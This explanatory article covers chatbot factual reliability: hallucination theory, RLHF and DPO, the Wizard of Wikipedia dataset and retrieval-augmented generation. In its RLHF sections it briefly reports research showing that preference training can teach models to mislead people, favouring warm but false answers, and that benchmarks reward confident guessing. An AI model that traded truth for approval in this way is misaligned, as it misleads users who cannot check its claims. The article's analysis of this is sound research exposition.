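# The factual reliability of knowledge-grounded dialogue systems and preference-trained chatbots

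## How chatbots come to state facts, and two ways of making them reliable

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. Nearly all current chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text to predict how a passage continues. People now ask chatbots factual questions they would once have taken to an encyclopedia or a search engine, and the answers are fluent whether or not they are true. Developers have two main ways of making the answers more reliable. In knowledge-grounded dialogue, the chatbot bases its reply on both the conversation and an identified text, such as a Wikipedia sentence or a web page. In preference-based training, developers adjust the model towards replies that people prefer, or that another model predicts they would prefer. Most chatbots in use today combine the two, since they are trained on preferences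 and can also search the web.

### Predicting the next word

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until the reply is complete. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product of many small predictions, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the subject. For a passage of just three tokens, a, b and c, the product is

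$$P_\theta(abc) = P_\theta(a) \cdot P_\theta(b \mid a) \cdot P_\theta(c \mid ab).$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. During pretraining, the long first phase, developers adjust the weights so that the model gives more probability to the tokens that came next in the training text. The model has no separate list of facts to consult. If it gives Einstein's birthday correctly, it does so because the weights make the right date the likely continuation.

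A base model, which has been pretrained but not trained further, does little more than continue text. Lambert gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gave a name, then went on to write about Florida's governor, a gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gave the name and the dates of both terms, then stopped. Both models named the right president, but their replies differed in form.

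Chatbots are less reliable on other facts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model will normally produce falsehoods even if every sentence in its training text was true.

Their proof relies on the fact that any language model can serve as a classifier, which counts a statement as valid if the model gives it more than some threshold probability and as an error otherwise. A model that hardly ever wrote falsehoods would classify well. But where the training text holds no pattern to learn from, as with a birthday it never mentions, no classifier can do well, so the model must give a good share of its probability to errors. Its error rate when writing is at least about twice its error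 rate as a classifier. Two corrections loosen this bound, but both are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones (a birthday has 364 wrong dates) and the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text. For arbitrary facts like birthdays, the result means that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

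This holds for base models only. Kalai and colleagues point out that anyone could build a system that never errs, using a fixed list of questions and answers, a calculator, and "I don't know" for everything else. They argue that finished chatbots still make things up because the usual tests reward guessing. If a model has a 30% chance of being right and only right answers earn a point, guessing is worth 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" is worth zero. If each wrong answer also loses a point, the same guess is worth −0.4 on average, so abstaining scores higher. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

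Missing knowledge may not fully explain the errors either. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) ties a model's recall of facts to its size and to how often the topic occurs in the training text, which fits the birthday result. But *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that Google's Gemini-3-Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts tested from popular Wikipedia pages and only modestly fewer from obscure ones, though the obscure facts were harder to elicit. Both accounts can be right, since even an obscure Wikipedia page is probably better represented in training text than a birthday in a single obituary. Either way, the rarer a fact is, the less a user can rely on a chatbot's confident statement of it.

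### Faithful, factual and approved

"Reliable" can mean several things. A reply is *faithful* if its source supports every claim in it, whether or not the source is right. It is *factual* if its claims are true, whether or not there was a source. It is *approved* if the people judging it like it, or prefer it to the alternative.

Suppose a visitor asks a museum's chatbot when the museum closes on Sundays. The chatbot's source is a 2023 leaflet that gives the closing time as five o'clock, but the museum now closes at four. The answer "five" would be faithful to the leaflet but false. If the chatbot answers "four", perhaps because it was trained on a newer web page, the reply is true but the leaflet doesn't support it. It might also answer that the museum is open until six, that a Sunday afternoon is a lovely time to come, and that there will be no need to rush. That closing time is both false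 and unsupported by the leaflet, but a visitor who can't check it might well rate this reply the highest of the three.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, similarly use separate notation for the correctness of an answer, the rating a person with limited time gives it, and the score from an automatic stand-in for that person. Training usually uses the automatic score, because the other two cost too much to collect at scale.

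Much of the research literature instead reports a single figure, the rate of "hallucination", but researchers use the word in two senses. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the older sense to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarization then applied it to anything in a summary that the original document did not support, whether or not it was true. As models began answering questions without a source document, researchers increasingly used the word to mean false statements. Liu and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, a model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher could call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher on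 general question answering could call it correct.

Work on dialogue has used both senses of "hallucination". Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, audited conversations in which speakers had a snippet of text to talk from, including some from Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection built on Wikipedia sentences. They counted a reply as hallucinated if the snippet did not support it, "even if it is true in the real world", and they included opinions and personal experiences. Kalai and colleagues use the term for plausible falsehoods, so they would not count a speaker's remark about loving a certain band.

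In the museum example, "four" and "six" are hallucinations in the source-based sense, while "five" and "six" are hallucinations in the truth-based sense. Two auditors using different senses would both report a hallucination rate of two in three, but they would agree only that "six" is a hallucination. Rates from the two kinds of study therefore cannot be compared directly, and a claim that a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%" (an example from Liu and colleagues) means little unless it specifies the reference against which replies were judged.

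Even papers that check claims against the same reference can count hallucinations differently. Liu and colleagues sort claims into true, false and unknown, and count only the false ones as hallucinations. Dziri and colleagues also count claims that the snippet doesn't support. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) use a broader reference in *HALLUHARD*, counting an answer as grounded if either the supplied documents or the knowledge in the model's weights supports it. Because nobody can directly inspect the weights for this support, they make the model cite sources, then check that each source exists and contains the claim. In one of their examples, the model cites a real paper on a question set but describes the set as covering time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper requires answers that do not change over time. *HalluLens* (2025) sensibly proposes keeping "factuality" for truth and "hallucination"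 for departures from the input or the training text, but this usage is not yet standard.

### Changing the input or changing the model

The probability of a reply y to a conversation x is $P_\theta(y \mid x)$, and the two remedies change different parts of that expression. Grounding changes x by adding a source to the conversation, and the model predicts a reply to the longer input. The source may be the leaflet or passages the system has just found by searching; the search-based method is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Developers may also train the model on conversations that people wrote from sources, but the system still supplies the source when the model replies. If the leaflet is out of date, the museum can replace it without retraining the model.

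Preference-based training changes the model's parameters, θ, so it affects every later conversation, including those for which no source exists. Correcting a mistake requires more training or a fix outside the model.

A model given a source in its input still draws on what it learned in training. It produces the most likely continuation, and the source is one influence on what is likely. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes earlier work on models that had to decide whether a statement follows from a given premise. Their answers could be influenced by whether the statement appeared in their training text, instead of relying on the premise. The museum's chatbot could likewise give a closing time from its training text instead of the one in its source.

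### How preference-based training works

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which in its classic form has three steps. In the first, developers collect prompts with good written answers and train the base model to imitate those answers by predicting them token by token, as in pretraining. The model then responds to questions instead of just continuing their text.

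Next come the judges. For one prompt the model produces two replies, A and B, and a person picks the better one. From many such choices developers train a *reward model*, usually a copy of the language model altered to put out a single number, r, for any prompt and reply. The numbers acquire meaning through the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of contests:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

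The logistic function σ turns any difference between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the predicted chance that a judge picks A is about 0.69. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same probability, because only the difference matters. Training minimizes the loss −log σ(r of the chosen reply − r of the rejected reply). In this example, the loss is 0.37 if the judge picked A and 1.17 if the judge picked B. If the judge picked B, training pushes the two scores towards the opposite order.

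A score is therefore always relative. Lambert stresses that the chosen answer in such data is often not correct, only better than the alternative shown. If one reply gives the museum's closing time as five and the other as six, a judge has to choose one even if both are wrong, and the reward model learns from that choice.

In the last step the language model writes replies to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the goal as

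$$\max_{\pi_\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

The model being trained is π<sub>θ</sub>, and π<sub>ref</sub> is a frozen copy of the model as it stood after the imitation step. The second term penalizes π<sub>θ</sub> for drifting from that copy. D<sub>KL</sub> measures how far apart the two models' probabilities are, and β sets how strong the penalty is. Without the penalty, the model could start producing odd replies that the reward model no longer scores accurately, or end up repeating one high-scoring answer.

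This goal has an exact solution. In the ideal trained model, each reply's probability is its starting probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the starting model gives the plain, true "four" three times as often as the warm, wrong "six", and the reward model scores the warm reply 1.2 and the plain one 0.4. With β at 0.4, training multiplies the odds of the warm reply by e², about 7.4, making it roughly two and a half times as likely as the true one. With β at 4, the factor is only 1.22, and the true reply remains more likely. If the judges in the training data had known the museum's hours and marked such wrong replies down, the true reply would have scored higher and training would have raised its odds instead.

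Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reaches for the same goal without a separate reward model. They turned the exact solution around, so that a reply's reward becomes β times the logarithm of how much likelier the reply has become since training began, plus a quantity that depends only on the prompt. In a comparison of two replies to one prompt that quantity cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can apply directly to pairs of a preferred reply y<sub>w</sub> and a rejected reply y<sub>l</sub>:

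$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Each update makes the preferred reply more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the updates are largest for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

These formulas contain prompts, replies, probabilities and a record of which reply somebody chose. None of them has a term for truth, because the method exists for qualities that nobody can write down as a rule. Lambert's example is a pair of short poems about an optimistic goldfish, where there is no right answer to check against. But the same method is also used for questions that do have right answers, and there the truth of a reply affects training only through the judges' choices.

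How much preference training rewards accuracy depends on what the judges know, how long they have and what their employer asks for. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had judges consider truthfulness but gave priority to helpfulness while collecting training data. They put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. Their judges agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Judges can still improve accuracy a good deal. Kalai and colleagues credit RLHF and DPO with reducing conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. A reasonably informed person can recognize those falsehoods on sight, but not a wrong birthday for a stranger.

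Lambert describes two other ways developers can train chatbots to be correct. One is to build preference pairs automatically, with a verified answer as the chosen reply and a wrong one as the rejected reply. The other is a newer stage of training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which replaces the judge's opinion with a check of the answer. Both work well for mathematics and for instructions that a program can test, but someone has to look up a fact such as a museum's Sunday hours.

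## Wizard of Wikipedia and the case for writing replies from a source

Developers can have a chatbot look up facts each time it replies, instead of checking them in advance. *Wizard of Wikipedia* (Dinan, Roller and colleagues, 2018) made an early and influential case for this. The Facebook AI Research team collected a large set of human conversations based on Wikipedia, then trained models to take part in similar ones. Most experimental chatbots of the time were sequence-to-sequence models, in which one network turns the recent conversation into a set of numbers and another writes a reply from them. If the conversation turned to Gouda cheese, such a model could use only what its weights had retained from training, an approach Dinan and colleagues called "generate and hope".

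Dinan and colleagues' main complaint was that models trained on film subtitles or Twitter gave empty replies, made up of generic remarks that would fit almost any conversation. They argued that a speaker needs knowledge of a subject to talk intelligently about it, and that a model should get this knowledge by reading a relevant text when it replies. They also cared about correctness. In the 2019 lecture *Putting together the threads of conversational AI*, co-author Jason Weston listed being "knowledgeable & correct" among the properties a chatbot should have.

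Reading from a source also has practical advantages. The source is easy to keep up to date, as Roller, Boureau and colleagues (2020) point out in *Open-Domain Conversational Agents*. If the system picks one sentence from the source before it writes, anyone can compare the reply with that sentence.

### Earlier datasets

Other researchers had already built dialogue models that drew on outside text. In *A Knowledge-Grounded Neural Conversation Model*, Ghazvininejad, Brockett and colleagues (2017) used 23 million general Twitter conversations and another million that mentioned particular businesses. When a user named a restaurant, the system searched 1.1 million customer tips from the review site Foursquare and passed the ten closest matches to the model. Judges found the main version's replies slightly more informative than those of a model without tips, and about equally appropriate. Ghazvininejad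 and colleagues called the tips "facts" but warned in a footnote that they may be subjective or inaccurate.

The people in those Twitter conversations had not been reading the tips, so the data could not show when outside text was useful to a speaker. Zhou, Prabhumoye and Black (2018), in *A Dataset for Document Grounded Conversations*, had paid workers discuss a document drawn from a film's Wikipedia article. In just over half of the 4,112 conversations, only one worker had the document. That worker used it to persuade the other to watch or avoid the film, and was not allowed to draw on personal knowledge. But the documents covered only 30 films, and the data link each turn to a section several sentences long. Dinan and colleagues wanted conversations on a wide range of topics, with a record of the exact sentence behind each reply.

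### Collecting the conversations

Wizard of Wikipedia based its topics on Persona-Chat, a dataset in which workers had invented short self-descriptions, such as a love of *Game of Thrones*. Other workers matched these to Wikipedia articles. The final list had 1,365 topics, including commuting, Gouda cheese and Arnold Schwarzenegger.

Each conversation had two workers. The *apprentice* played a curious learner who was supposed to explore the topic in depth and keep the conversation fun. The *wizard* played the expert and could read Wikipedia passages that the apprentice could not see. The set-up resembles a "Wizard of Oz" experiment, in which a hidden person plays the part of a machine, except that a model was meant to replace the wizard later.

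One of the two chose the topic and wrote first. After each message from the apprentice, a search system looked for passages that might help the wizard reply. It returned the first paragraphs of seven articles for the apprentice's message and of seven for the wizard's previous message, along with the first ten sentences of the article on the original topic. The search compared texts by the words and phrases they shared, giving more weight to rare ones. Dinan and colleagues kept the search system fixed so that they could show its results to the workers. They noted that a model could in principle learn to search better, and later systems did.

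The wizard now had about 61 sentences to choose from. They clicked the one most relevant to the reply they wanted to make, or "no sentence used", which wizards chose 6.2% of the time, and then wrote the reply. They were told to use the sentence in a relevant reply without parroting it, and to make the information fun if possible. Each speaker had to take at least four or five turns before either could end the conversation.

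In one published example, the apprentice is a lifeguard and asks whether the wizard knows anything about saving lives in water. The wizard is impressed and asks to hear more. The apprentice explains that the job is to keep people from drowning or getting hurt. The search results then include a sentence from the article on lifeguards about how the lifeguard service in some areas also carries out mountain rescues. The wizard writes that they have heard of lifeguards helping with mountain rescues and asks whether the apprentice does this too. When the apprentice asks how the wizard knows so much, the wizard replies that they have spent time around beaches, have always admired lifeguards and are not a very strong swimmer.

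The remark about mountain rescues follows the instructions, because the source supports it and the wizard has turned it into a question. The remark about swimming has no source, and couldn't have one in Wikipedia. It is fine for a person to say, but a model that imitates it learns to make claims about itself that no text supports. Such remarks are one reason Dziri and colleagues, in their later audit, carefully counted what the wizards had added.

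The dataset contains 22,311 conversations with 201,999 turns. Dinan and colleagues used 18,430 conversations for training and 1,948 for validation, and split the rest into two test sets. The *seen* set has 965 conversations on 533 topics that also occur in the training data, and the *unseen* set has 968 conversations on 58 topics that do not. The unseen set better tests whether a model reads its source, because the model cannot have learned what to say about those topics from the training conversations. The data are public, and the *Wizard of Wikipedia* page on ParlAI, Facebook's platform for dialogue research, documents the field that stores the wizard's chosen sentence for each turn.

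Researchers still use Wizard of Wikipedia. *Efficient Tuning of Large Language Models for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation* (2025) uses it as one of the tests for a method of adapting large language models. *Topical-Chat* (Gopalakrishnan, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2023) built on its design but dropped the separate speaker roles and gave both speakers something to read, including newspaper articles and "fun facts" from the discussion site Reddit. It contains about 11,000 conversations across eight broad topics. Speakers marked the source of each message, which could be personal knowledge.

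### The Transformer Memory Network

The model that takes over the wizard's role is called a Transformer Memory Network. Nearly all current language models are based on the Transformer, a kind of neural network, and a memory network looks up information in a store of texts.

The model begins with the same search that the human wizards used. It splits the results into single sentences and puts the article's title in front of each, so that a sentence beginning "It is usually made from dairy products" still carries the information that it is about ice cream. A Transformer then turns the conversation x into a vector (a list of numbers) $h_x$, and each sentence $m_i$ into a vector $h_i$. The model scores each sentence by multiplying the two vectors together, and turns the scores into probabilities:

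$$p_i = \frac{e^{h_x \cdot h_i}}{\sum_j e^{h_x \cdot h_j}}.$$

After this attention step, the model performs knowledge selection, keeping only the sentence with the highest probability, $m_{\text{best}}$. A decoder then uses the encoded sentence and the encoded conversation to write a reply token by token.

In the *end-to-end* version, a single model learns to select and to write at the same time, by minimizing

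$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{NLL}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{knowledge}}.$$

L<sub>NLL</sub> is the negative log-likelihood of the human wizard's reply, which is small when the model gives that reply a high probability. L<sub>knowledge</sub> is −log p<sub>i</sub> for the sentence that the wizard clicked. A model that gave 61 sentences equal probability would have a knowledge loss of 4.11, and one that gave the wizard's sentence a probability of 0.25 would have a loss of 1.39. The weight λ balances the two losses. When λ is zero, the model is not directly trained to select the wizard's sentence. Adding the knowledge loss raised the share of turns on which the end-to-end model picked the wizard's sentence from 13.4% to 21.1% on seen topics, and from 11.8% to 14.3% on unseen ones.

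The *two-stage* version trains one model to select a source sentence and another to write the reply. This lets each specialize, but the writer has to work with whatever sentence it gets, even a bad one. To make the writer more robust, Dinan and colleagues introduced *knowledge dropout*, which hides the sentence in a fraction of the training examples. This teaches the writer to manage without the source, even though the model is meant to use one. The technique also sped up training.

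Dinan and colleagues also built models that rank the replies people wrote in the training data and return the best match instead of writing a new one. The paper calls these retrieval models, but "ranking models" avoids confusion with the search for passages. The version with knowledge blends all the retrieved sentences, weighted by attention, and uses the blend to help rank the replies.

The generative models use the source in two ways. It is part of the input, and in training the wizard's choice of sentence serves as a target for the selector. The decoder can still write words the source doesn't support, because it can choose any token in its vocabulary at every step and neither part of the loss compares the reply with the sentence. L<sub>NLL</sub> rewards the model for reproducing whatever the wizard wrote, including remarks about swimming, and L<sub>knowledge</sub> trains only the choice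 of sentence. The model also cannot check whether the sentence is true.

### Picking the sentence and using it

The best selector picked the same sentence as the human wizard 25.5% of the time on seen topics and 22.9% on unseen ones. Random choice would have scored 2.7% and 2.3%, and a simple word-overlap method scored 5.8% and 7.6%. Much of the success on unseen topics came from pretraining on Reddit conversations. Without it, the same kind of model scored only 12.2% on those topics.

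Models pick the same sentence as the wizard about a quarter of the time, and people do no better. Kim, Ahn and Kim (2020), in *Sequential Latent Knowledge Selection for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue*, asked people to guess which sentence the wizard had chosen in 20 of the conversations. They got 17.1% right, or 83.7% when they could also see the wizard's reply. The low scores therefore mostly reflect how many sentences would have been suitable. After a remark about keeping swimmers safe, a wizard could reasonably mention mountain rescues or first-aid training. Apprentices ask a question in only about one in seven of their messages, so the conversation seldom determines which fact must come next. The models presumably did better than the people because they were trained on thousands of wizards' choices and could learn their habits.

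Sun, Ren and Ren (2023), in *Generative Knowledge Selection for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogues*, improved selection accuracy to 34.2% on seen topics and 36.6% on unseen ones. Earlier selectors mostly judged each sentence separately, which made a phrase like "This work led to their" hard to interpret. Sun and colleagues gave the model a whole passage with numbered snippets and trained it to write the number of the one to use.

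Dinan and colleagues scored the replies themselves by their word overlap with the reply the human wizard had written. The F1 score combines the share of the model's words that occur in the human reply with the share of the human's words that occur in the model's. The figures below are for the generative models, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Own choice of sentence, seen topics | Own choice, unseen topics | Wizard's sentence, seen topics | Wizard's sentence, unseen topics |
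|---|---|---|---|---|
| No source | 17.8 | 14.0 | – | – |
| End-to-end | 16.9 | 14.4 | 35.5 | 32.2 |
| Two-stage with knowledge dropout | 18.9 | 17.3 | 30.6 | 28.0 |

When the researchers supplied the wizard's own sentence, the end-to-end model's overlap roughly doubled, which shows that the decoder uses the text it is given. The benefit was much smaller when the models had to choose a sentence themselves, and on seen topics the end-to-end model did slightly worse than the model with no source. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the human reply, shows a similar pattern. On seen topics the model with no source scored 41.8, against 46.5 for the best model that chose its own sentence. Dinan and colleagues write that both of their designs outperform the model without knowledge, but on seen topics this holds consistently only when the wizard's sentence is supplied. On unseen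 topics the two-stage model beat the model with no source on both measures, though its lead in perplexity was small (84.8 against 87.0).

Word overlap is a rough guide to quality. A model loses points for picking a different but equally suitable sentence, but very few for getting a crucial detail wrong. For example, "The museum closes at five on Sundays" shares six of its seven words with "The museum closes at four on Sundays", which gives an F1 of about 86.

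### What people thought of the conversations

Dinan and colleagues then had paid workers talk to the models. Each worker chose a topic from two or three, chatted for three to five turns and rated how much they liked the conversation, from 1 to 5. The study included 546 conversations and 464 raters. For comparison, 100 of the conversations were between two people, neither of whom could see Wikipedia passages on screen. The researchers also measured the word overlap between each partner's messages and the first ten sentences of the topic's Wikipedia article, to estimate roughly how much knowledge the partner conveyed. The table gives average ratings, with standard deviations in brackets.

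| Conversation partner | Rating, seen topics | Wikipedia overlap, seen | Rating, unseen topics | Wikipedia overlap, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.13 (1.08) | 11.1 | 4.34 (0.98) | 10.6 |
| Ranking model, no source | 3.33 (1.30) | 19.8 | 3.12 (1.34) | 13.7 |
| Ranking model with source | 3.43 (1.10) | 23.4 | 3.14 (1.31) | 16.3 |
| Generative model, no source | 2.11 (1.11) | 15.3 | 2.54 (1.38) | 10.1 |
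| Two-stage generative model with source | 2.92 (1.33) | 30.0 | 2.93 (1.30) | 26.2 |

Access to a source raised the generative model's rating from 2.11 to 2.92 on seen topics and from 2.54 to 2.93 on unseen ones, an average gain that Roller and colleagues put at 26%. But the generative model with a source conveyed the most Wikipedia content of any partner and still scored below the ranking model without one. The source made no significant difference to the ranking models' ratings. People gave by far their highest ratings to other people, who conveyed very little Wikipedia content.

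It is also unclear how much of the generative model's gain came from knowledge. Without a source, the model tended to repeat itself, and in one reply it listed the ingredients of cookies as "flour, oil, oil, and oil". With a source it did this much less, because it copied long stretches of Wikipedia instead. Raters may simply have preferred a partner that didn't repeat itself. But the model that copied often failed to invite a response, and relied on formulas like "I don't know, but I do know that", followed by an excerpt. The ranking models used replies written by people, which kept the conversation moving. Roller and colleagues report that larger pretraining datasets and better generation methods, such as requiring a minimum length, later removed the ranking models' advantage.

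The best evidence for reading from a source is that the generative model's rating hardly changed between seen and unseen topics, while the rating of the ranking model with a source fell from 3.43 to 3.14. On an unseen topic, the ranking model could return only replies that people had already written about something else. When a user asked it where to go in Ireland, which was an unseen topic, it recommended Thrace, Crete and the Ionian Islands, all of which are in Greece.

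None of the scores measured whether the replies were true. In *ACUTE-EVAL*, Li, Weston and Roller (2019) note that the original study, which Weston and Roller had also worked on, asked people only about engagingness. They also explain that ratings from 1 to 5 are hard to compare across studies because raters use the scale differently and the first system they meet affects how they score the next. They instead showed people two whole conversations side by side and asked which speaker was better in some respect. For the Wizard of Wikipedia conversations, one question was which speaker was more knowledgeable. This is closer to a test of accuracy, but it still measures people's impressions, and a speaker who confidently gives a wrong date can seem knowledgeable.

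Dinan and colleagues read 20 conversations from each experimental setting to look for errors. They judged the generative model with a source to be generally accurate but found that it sometimes gave a wrong date, name or word, though they did not count how often. In one conversation, the model wrote that Granny Smith apples had been grown for thousands of years in Asia and Europe and that European colonists had brought them to North America. That is true of apples in general, but the Granny Smith is a nineteenth-century Australian variety. The user replied that the apples had been around far longer than they had thought.

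Someone has to check the facts to catch a mistake like this, because the reply reads well and may closely follow a real Wikipedia sentence. In 2023, Sun and colleagues added such a check by having three experts look up the content of replies on Google and mark each reply as factual or not.

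## Searching for knowledge during the conversation

The Wizard of Wikipedia models could read only about 61 sentences, which a fixed search system chose by matching words, so they had no way to find an article the search missed. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) made the search trainable in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, mainly for systems that answer questions. Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021) adapted the method to dialogue in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*. They trained their models on Wizard of Wikipedia and, unlike Dinan and colleagues, had people judge how often the replies contained something false.

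In one test conversation, the user called the footballer Thierry Henry one of their favorite players and asked what the chatbot thought. With no source to consult, BART, a Transformer with 400 million parameters, replied that Henry was a great player who was born in 1931 and played for England's youth teams. Henry is French and was born in 1977. The same model got both facts right when it could search Wikipedia first.

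### Searching by meaning

Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. A word-matching search can miss a passage that expresses the query's idea in different words, though it works well for rare names like "Thierry Henry". So they used *dense vectors*, much as the Transformer Memory Network had done to choose among its 61 sentences. One Transformer turns the input x into a vector q(x), another turns each passage z into a vector d(z), and the dot product of the two vectors is the passage's score. The two Transformers had already learned from quiz and search-engine questions to give high scores to passages that contain the answer.

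The system computes the vectors for all 21 million passages in advance. When a message arrives, it computes only q(x) and looks for the highest-scoring passages with an approximate method that avoids checking every one. It keeps the best few, often five, and turns their scores into weights that add up to one, as in the Transformer Memory Network. In the formulas below, $p_\eta(z \mid x)$ is the weight of passage z.

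Training updates q(x) and the model that writes the reply but keeps the passage vectors fixed, because changing them would mean recomputing 21 million vectors.

On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, one version of the system answered 31.8% of questions correctly when it searched by matching words. Searching with dense vectors raised this to 41.2%, and training the search further raised it to 44.0%. Word matching did slightly better than dense vectors on a fact-checking test, probably because the claims in that test contain many names.

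### Mixing several passages

Once the system has its passages, it has to write one reply from all of them. Lewis and colleagues proposed two ways to do this. In *RAG-Sequence*, the model works out how likely the whole reply would be if it had read only one of the passages, then averages over the passages by weight:

$$P(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z} p_\eta(z \mid x) \prod_{i} p_\theta(y_i \mid x, z, y_{<i}).$$

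Here y<sub>i</sub> is the reply's i-th token and y<sub><i</sub> stands for the tokens before it. *RAG-Token* averages over the passages afresh for each token, so the sum moves inside the product:

$$P(y \mid x) \approx \prod_{i} \sum_{z} p_\eta(z \mid x)\, p_\theta(y_i \mid x, z, y_{<i}).$$

Suppose the search returns two pages for the conversation about Henry. Henry's own page has a weight of 0.7, and the page of his teammate Patrick Vieira, who was born in Dakar in 1976, has a weight of 0.3. The model is about to state a year and a place of birth. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat each as a single token and let the model give them these probabilities after reading each page:

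| Token | After reading Henry's page | After reading Vieira's page |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1976 | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| Les Ulis (Henry's birthplace) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Dakar | 0.05 | 0.8 |

The probability of "1977" is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, and that of "1976" is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.275. The right year is still more likely, but the wrong page raises the probability of the wrong year to 0.275, from 0.05 with the right page alone.

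The two formulas give the same result for a single token but differ once there are two. For example, the false reply that Henry was born in 1977 in Dakar takes the year from one page and the place from the other. Neither page makes the whole reply likely, so RAG-Sequence gives it a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.8, or about 0.06. RAG-Token multiplies the average probabilities of the two tokens, 0.66 × 0.275, and gets 0.18. The true reply is still the most likely under both formulas, but RAG-Token makes this false one about three times as probable as RAG-Sequence does.

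The system learns to search through the same arithmetic. If the reply in the training data has "1977", Henry's page supplied 0.63 of the 0.66, or 95%, which is more than its 70% weight. Training therefore raises that page's score and lowers the other's. Nobody has to label the right passage, because a passage gains weight whenever it makes the training reply more likely.

Joining facts from different pages is useful when the pages are about the same thing. Lewis and colleagues had RAG-Token write a quiz clue about Hemingway from five passages. It relied mostly on one passage to begin the title *The Sun Also Rises* and on another to begin *A Farewell to Arms*. After the first token of each title, no passage mattered much more than the others. BART, the language model that generates RAG-Token's text, could complete both titles without any source, so the passages had only prompted it to recall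 them. On Natural Questions, the system also answered correctly 11.8% of the time when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer. A system that searches may therefore still draw part of its reply from the model's weights.

The passages still had a large influence on the answers. Lewis and colleagues asked the system who held each of 82 political offices that had changed hands between 2016 and 2018, using a copy of Wikipedia from each year. With the copy from the matching year, the system named about 70% of the leaders correctly. It named only 12% of the 2016 leaders with the 2018 copy, and 4% of the 2018 leaders with the 2016 copy. Replacing the copy therefore updated the answers without any retraining.

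A third method, *Fusion-in-Decoder*, lets the model look at all the passages at once. Izacard and Grave (2020), in *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering*, join each passage to the question and encode each pair separately. The decoder, which writes the answer, then reads all the encoded pairs together:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{i} p_\theta\big(y_i \mid E(x, z_1), \dots, E(x, z_k),\, y_{<i}\big),$$

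where E is the encoder. Encoding the passages separately keeps the cost down, since ten times as many passages take ten times as much encoding work instead of a hundred times. The answers kept improving up to 100 passages. A model with 770 million parameters and Wikipedia to search got 44.1% of Natural Questions right, against 36.6% for a model with 11 billion parameters and no source.

This formula contains no passage weights, so it gives the search no training signal about which passages helped. Shuster and colleagues solved this problem by training the search with RAG first and then using it with Fusion-in-Decoder, a combination they called FiD-RAG.

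### From questions to conversations

A question usually makes clear what to search for, but a conversation may not contain one. In another of Shuster and colleagues' test conversations, the user has been talking about Elvis Presley and writes that they would love to tour his home, then asks which of his songs the chatbot likes best. The message doesn't mention Elvis by name, so a search based on it alone could return pages that have nothing to do with him. If the system searches with the whole conversation instead, the query also includes Graceland, a planned vacation and relatives in Tennessee. And when the user gives an opinion, like the one about Thierry Henry, many different facts would make a good reply.

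Before it was trained on the conversations, the search trained on quiz questions returned a top passage containing the human wizard's sentence in only 5.8% of cases on seen topics. Training on the conversations raised this to 28.1%, and the figure for unseen topics was 25.7%. This is a good result for a search through 21 million passages, because people found it hard to guess the wizard's sentence even from a much shorter list.

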